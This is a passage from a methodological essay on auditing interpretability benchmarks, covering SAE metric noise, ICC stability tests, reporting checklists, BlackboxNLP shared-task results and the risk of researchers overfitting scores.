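An auditor could separate the effects of the two changes by averaging sae-probes scores over random sets of five datasets. If these averages are as noisy as the default metric, the number of datasets probably explains the difference in noise. If they are much less noisy, the new classifier or the choice of datasets explains part of the difference. This distinction is useful to benchmark designers because changing a classifier is easier than finding a hundred datasets.

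Scoring snapshots also took much of the audit's time. Each Matryoshka run took about 3 hours to train, but scoring its 11 snapshots took about 26. Scoring only the last snapshot would have cut the time per run from 29 hours to just over 5, so the audit could have trained and scored about 16 runs per variant in the same time, instead of three.

This would more than halve the standard error of each variant's average for SCR top-20, where most of the noise comes from the training seed. The benefit for sae-probes is less certain because its scores vary more between snapshots than between training runs. An auditor who scores only final snapshots also can't see whether the score falls during training, so the order above keeps five snapshots for the very different SAEs.

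### A stability check and a reporting checklist

For automated interpretability, van der Ben and colleagues propose a test that researchers can run before they interpret a score:

1. Choose one part of the process to vary. The default is the random draw of example texts, which is the cheapest to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Score the same latents several times, changing only that part.
3. Calculate the ICC. A value below 0.5 fails.
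4. Compare the lists of top-scoring latents. The overlap should be at least twice what chance would produce.

None of Van der Ben and colleagues' own four scores passes the ICC limit when the examples are redrawn. They describe passing as a minimum condition for comparing papers and say it doesn't guarantee that a score is valid.

The limit for top-scoring latents is too lenient for anyone who plans to use them. Suppose there are 250 latents and two top-ten lists have one in common. The overlap is 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.6 times the chance level, so the lists pass even though nine of the ten latents changed. Two random lists would share at least one latent about a third of the time. A researcher who wants to steer a model with the top ten might reasonably ask for at least five to reappear, which is about 16 times the chance level.

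The ICC limit can also be too strict. It comes from a general reliability guideline published in a chiropractic medicine journal, and it applies to individual latents, whereas a comparison of two SAEs relies on averages.

Van der Ben and colleagues also ask papers to report five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- how many example texts the explainer saw and how they were chosen
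- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the explainer model
- at least one measure of stability

The list leaves out the scoring model, which their own experiments held fixed. The list should include it, along with the prompts, the number of latents and the number of training runs.

Experience in retrieval suggests that a checklist will have limited effect if nobody enforces it. The journal *TOIS* told authors to report the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value of any significance test. Sakai found 162 *TOIS* papers from 2006 to 2015 with results that seemed to need a test, and 46 of them had none. Across *TOIS* and the SIGIR conference, only 200 of the 565 papers that included a test gave an exact p-value or a test statistic. Another 167 papers described their improvements with words like "significant" without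 mentioning a test.

The share of papers without a test fell from 42% in 2006 to 24% in 2015. A leaderboard could speed up this improvement by rejecting entries with missing fields, as it already does with files in the wrong format.

### What shared tasks would have to keep

Most of the retrieval audits described earlier reused old results. Voorhees and colleagues could rescore TREC-8's runs in 2022, more than two decades after research groups submitted them, because the runs still existed. NIST, which organises TREC and doesn't sell a search engine, collected 129 runs for TREC-8. With each run's results for every topic, later researchers could calculate swap rates and discriminative power without building any systems.

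The BlackboxNLP competition is the closest counterpart in interpretability. Its organisers scored every entry on private test data and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Teams had to upload their circuits, or the code and trained parts of their methods, to online repositories. An auditor could rescore those files on the public test questions as long as the teams keep them online.

The published results are much sparser than TREC's. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) received ten methods from four teams and allowed partial entries. Its results table for MIB's performance score lists five submitted methods and has scores in only 21 of their 55 cells. Only three of the 11 combinations of task and model have scores for all five. Three of the ten pairs of methods change order between two of those combinations, the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2 and the colour questions on Qwen-2.5. Both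 the task and the model differ, so the table can't show which one caused the changes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* also reports only average scores, not results for each question. This matters most for the colour questions, whose private test set has 50 examples. In the track on finding where a model stores a quantity, one entry scored 95% on Llama-3.1 8B and the strongest baseline scored 94%. With 50 independent questions, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 3 points. The organisers averaged over layers, but this adds no new questions. If they published which questions each method got right, an auditor could run a paired test, which is often more sensitive.

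*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) ran into a similar limit when it found no significant difference between two versions of its own method on Qwen-2.5, and it called for larger experiments.

Two of the eight organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also co-wrote the entry that did especially well on the distance score. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and isn't evidence of unfair treatment. But it would help if the organisers stated who could see the private data, or if a group with no entry did the scoring.

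BlackboxNLP has since given more attention to reliability. For its next workshop, BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a special track on reproducible and reliable interpretability. For a related challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) invited participants to recheck published results with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones, and welcomed negative results. The most useful next step for meta-evaluation would be an archive with one row for every method, question and seed.

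### Auditing too early

One objection to auditing a young field's benchmarks is that the work may soon be obsolete. Barez and colleagues describe the scope and standards of interpretability as still evolving. In a 2025 report that Chanin cites, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. If other teams do the same, auditors will have used hundreds of hours of computing to validate scores that few people need. An early audit could also reject a sound metric because the panel was too small, or give official standing to one that later proves inadequate.

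The time the tests take is a good reason to run them in stages. The early tests, repeats and broken copies, take about 22 hours. At the speeds in the audit, scoring 200 SAEs on SCR and TPP takes 130 to 270 hours, so the early tests would save more time than they take even if they only stopped one large study from using those two metrics.

The risk of a wrong verdict is harder to remove, but an auditor can reduce it by limiting each verdict to the settings, language model and panel tested, and by saying what evidence would change it. For example, Chanin's results on close variants come from one layer of one language model and fairly short training runs, so a metric that failed there might work on a larger model.

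### When the score becomes a target

A metric can also become less useful after it passes an audit. Once researchers optimise a score, they may find ways to raise it without improving quality, a problem often called Goodhart's law. For example, a designer could probably raise an SAE's SCR score by spreading features over more latents, which would make the SAE less interpretable.

This may have happened in the competition. Two entries added non-linear steps to a method that looks for a quantity in the model's activations, and beat the baseline on most of the tasks they entered. For the continent of a city in Llama-3.1 8B, for example, average accuracy rose from 75% to 83% or 84%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that such flexible methods can find almost any feature, even ones the model doesn't have, and calls for more controls. The higher accuracy may therefore partly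 reflect what the method learned during its own training.

Private test data stops entrants from fitting their methods to particular questions, but a method that exploits the scoring rule will do just as well on new questions. Repeated submissions can also inflate a team's best score. BlackboxNLP allowed two submissions a week for about 11 weeks, or roughly 22 per team. If 22 entries were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the best would still score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. The organisers could avoid this by keeping a second private test set and using it once, for the final ranking.

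Chanin takes a different view of targets and complains that the current metrics are too noisy for the field to optimise. The complaint is fair, because researchers can't build on small improvements they can't detect. Organisers can give the field a target and still guard against its misuse if they audit the winning methods as well as the metric. They could run each winning method on a copy of the language model with randomised weights. If a method still "finds" the carried 1 in a network that can't add, its score on the real model is not evidence that the model stores it.
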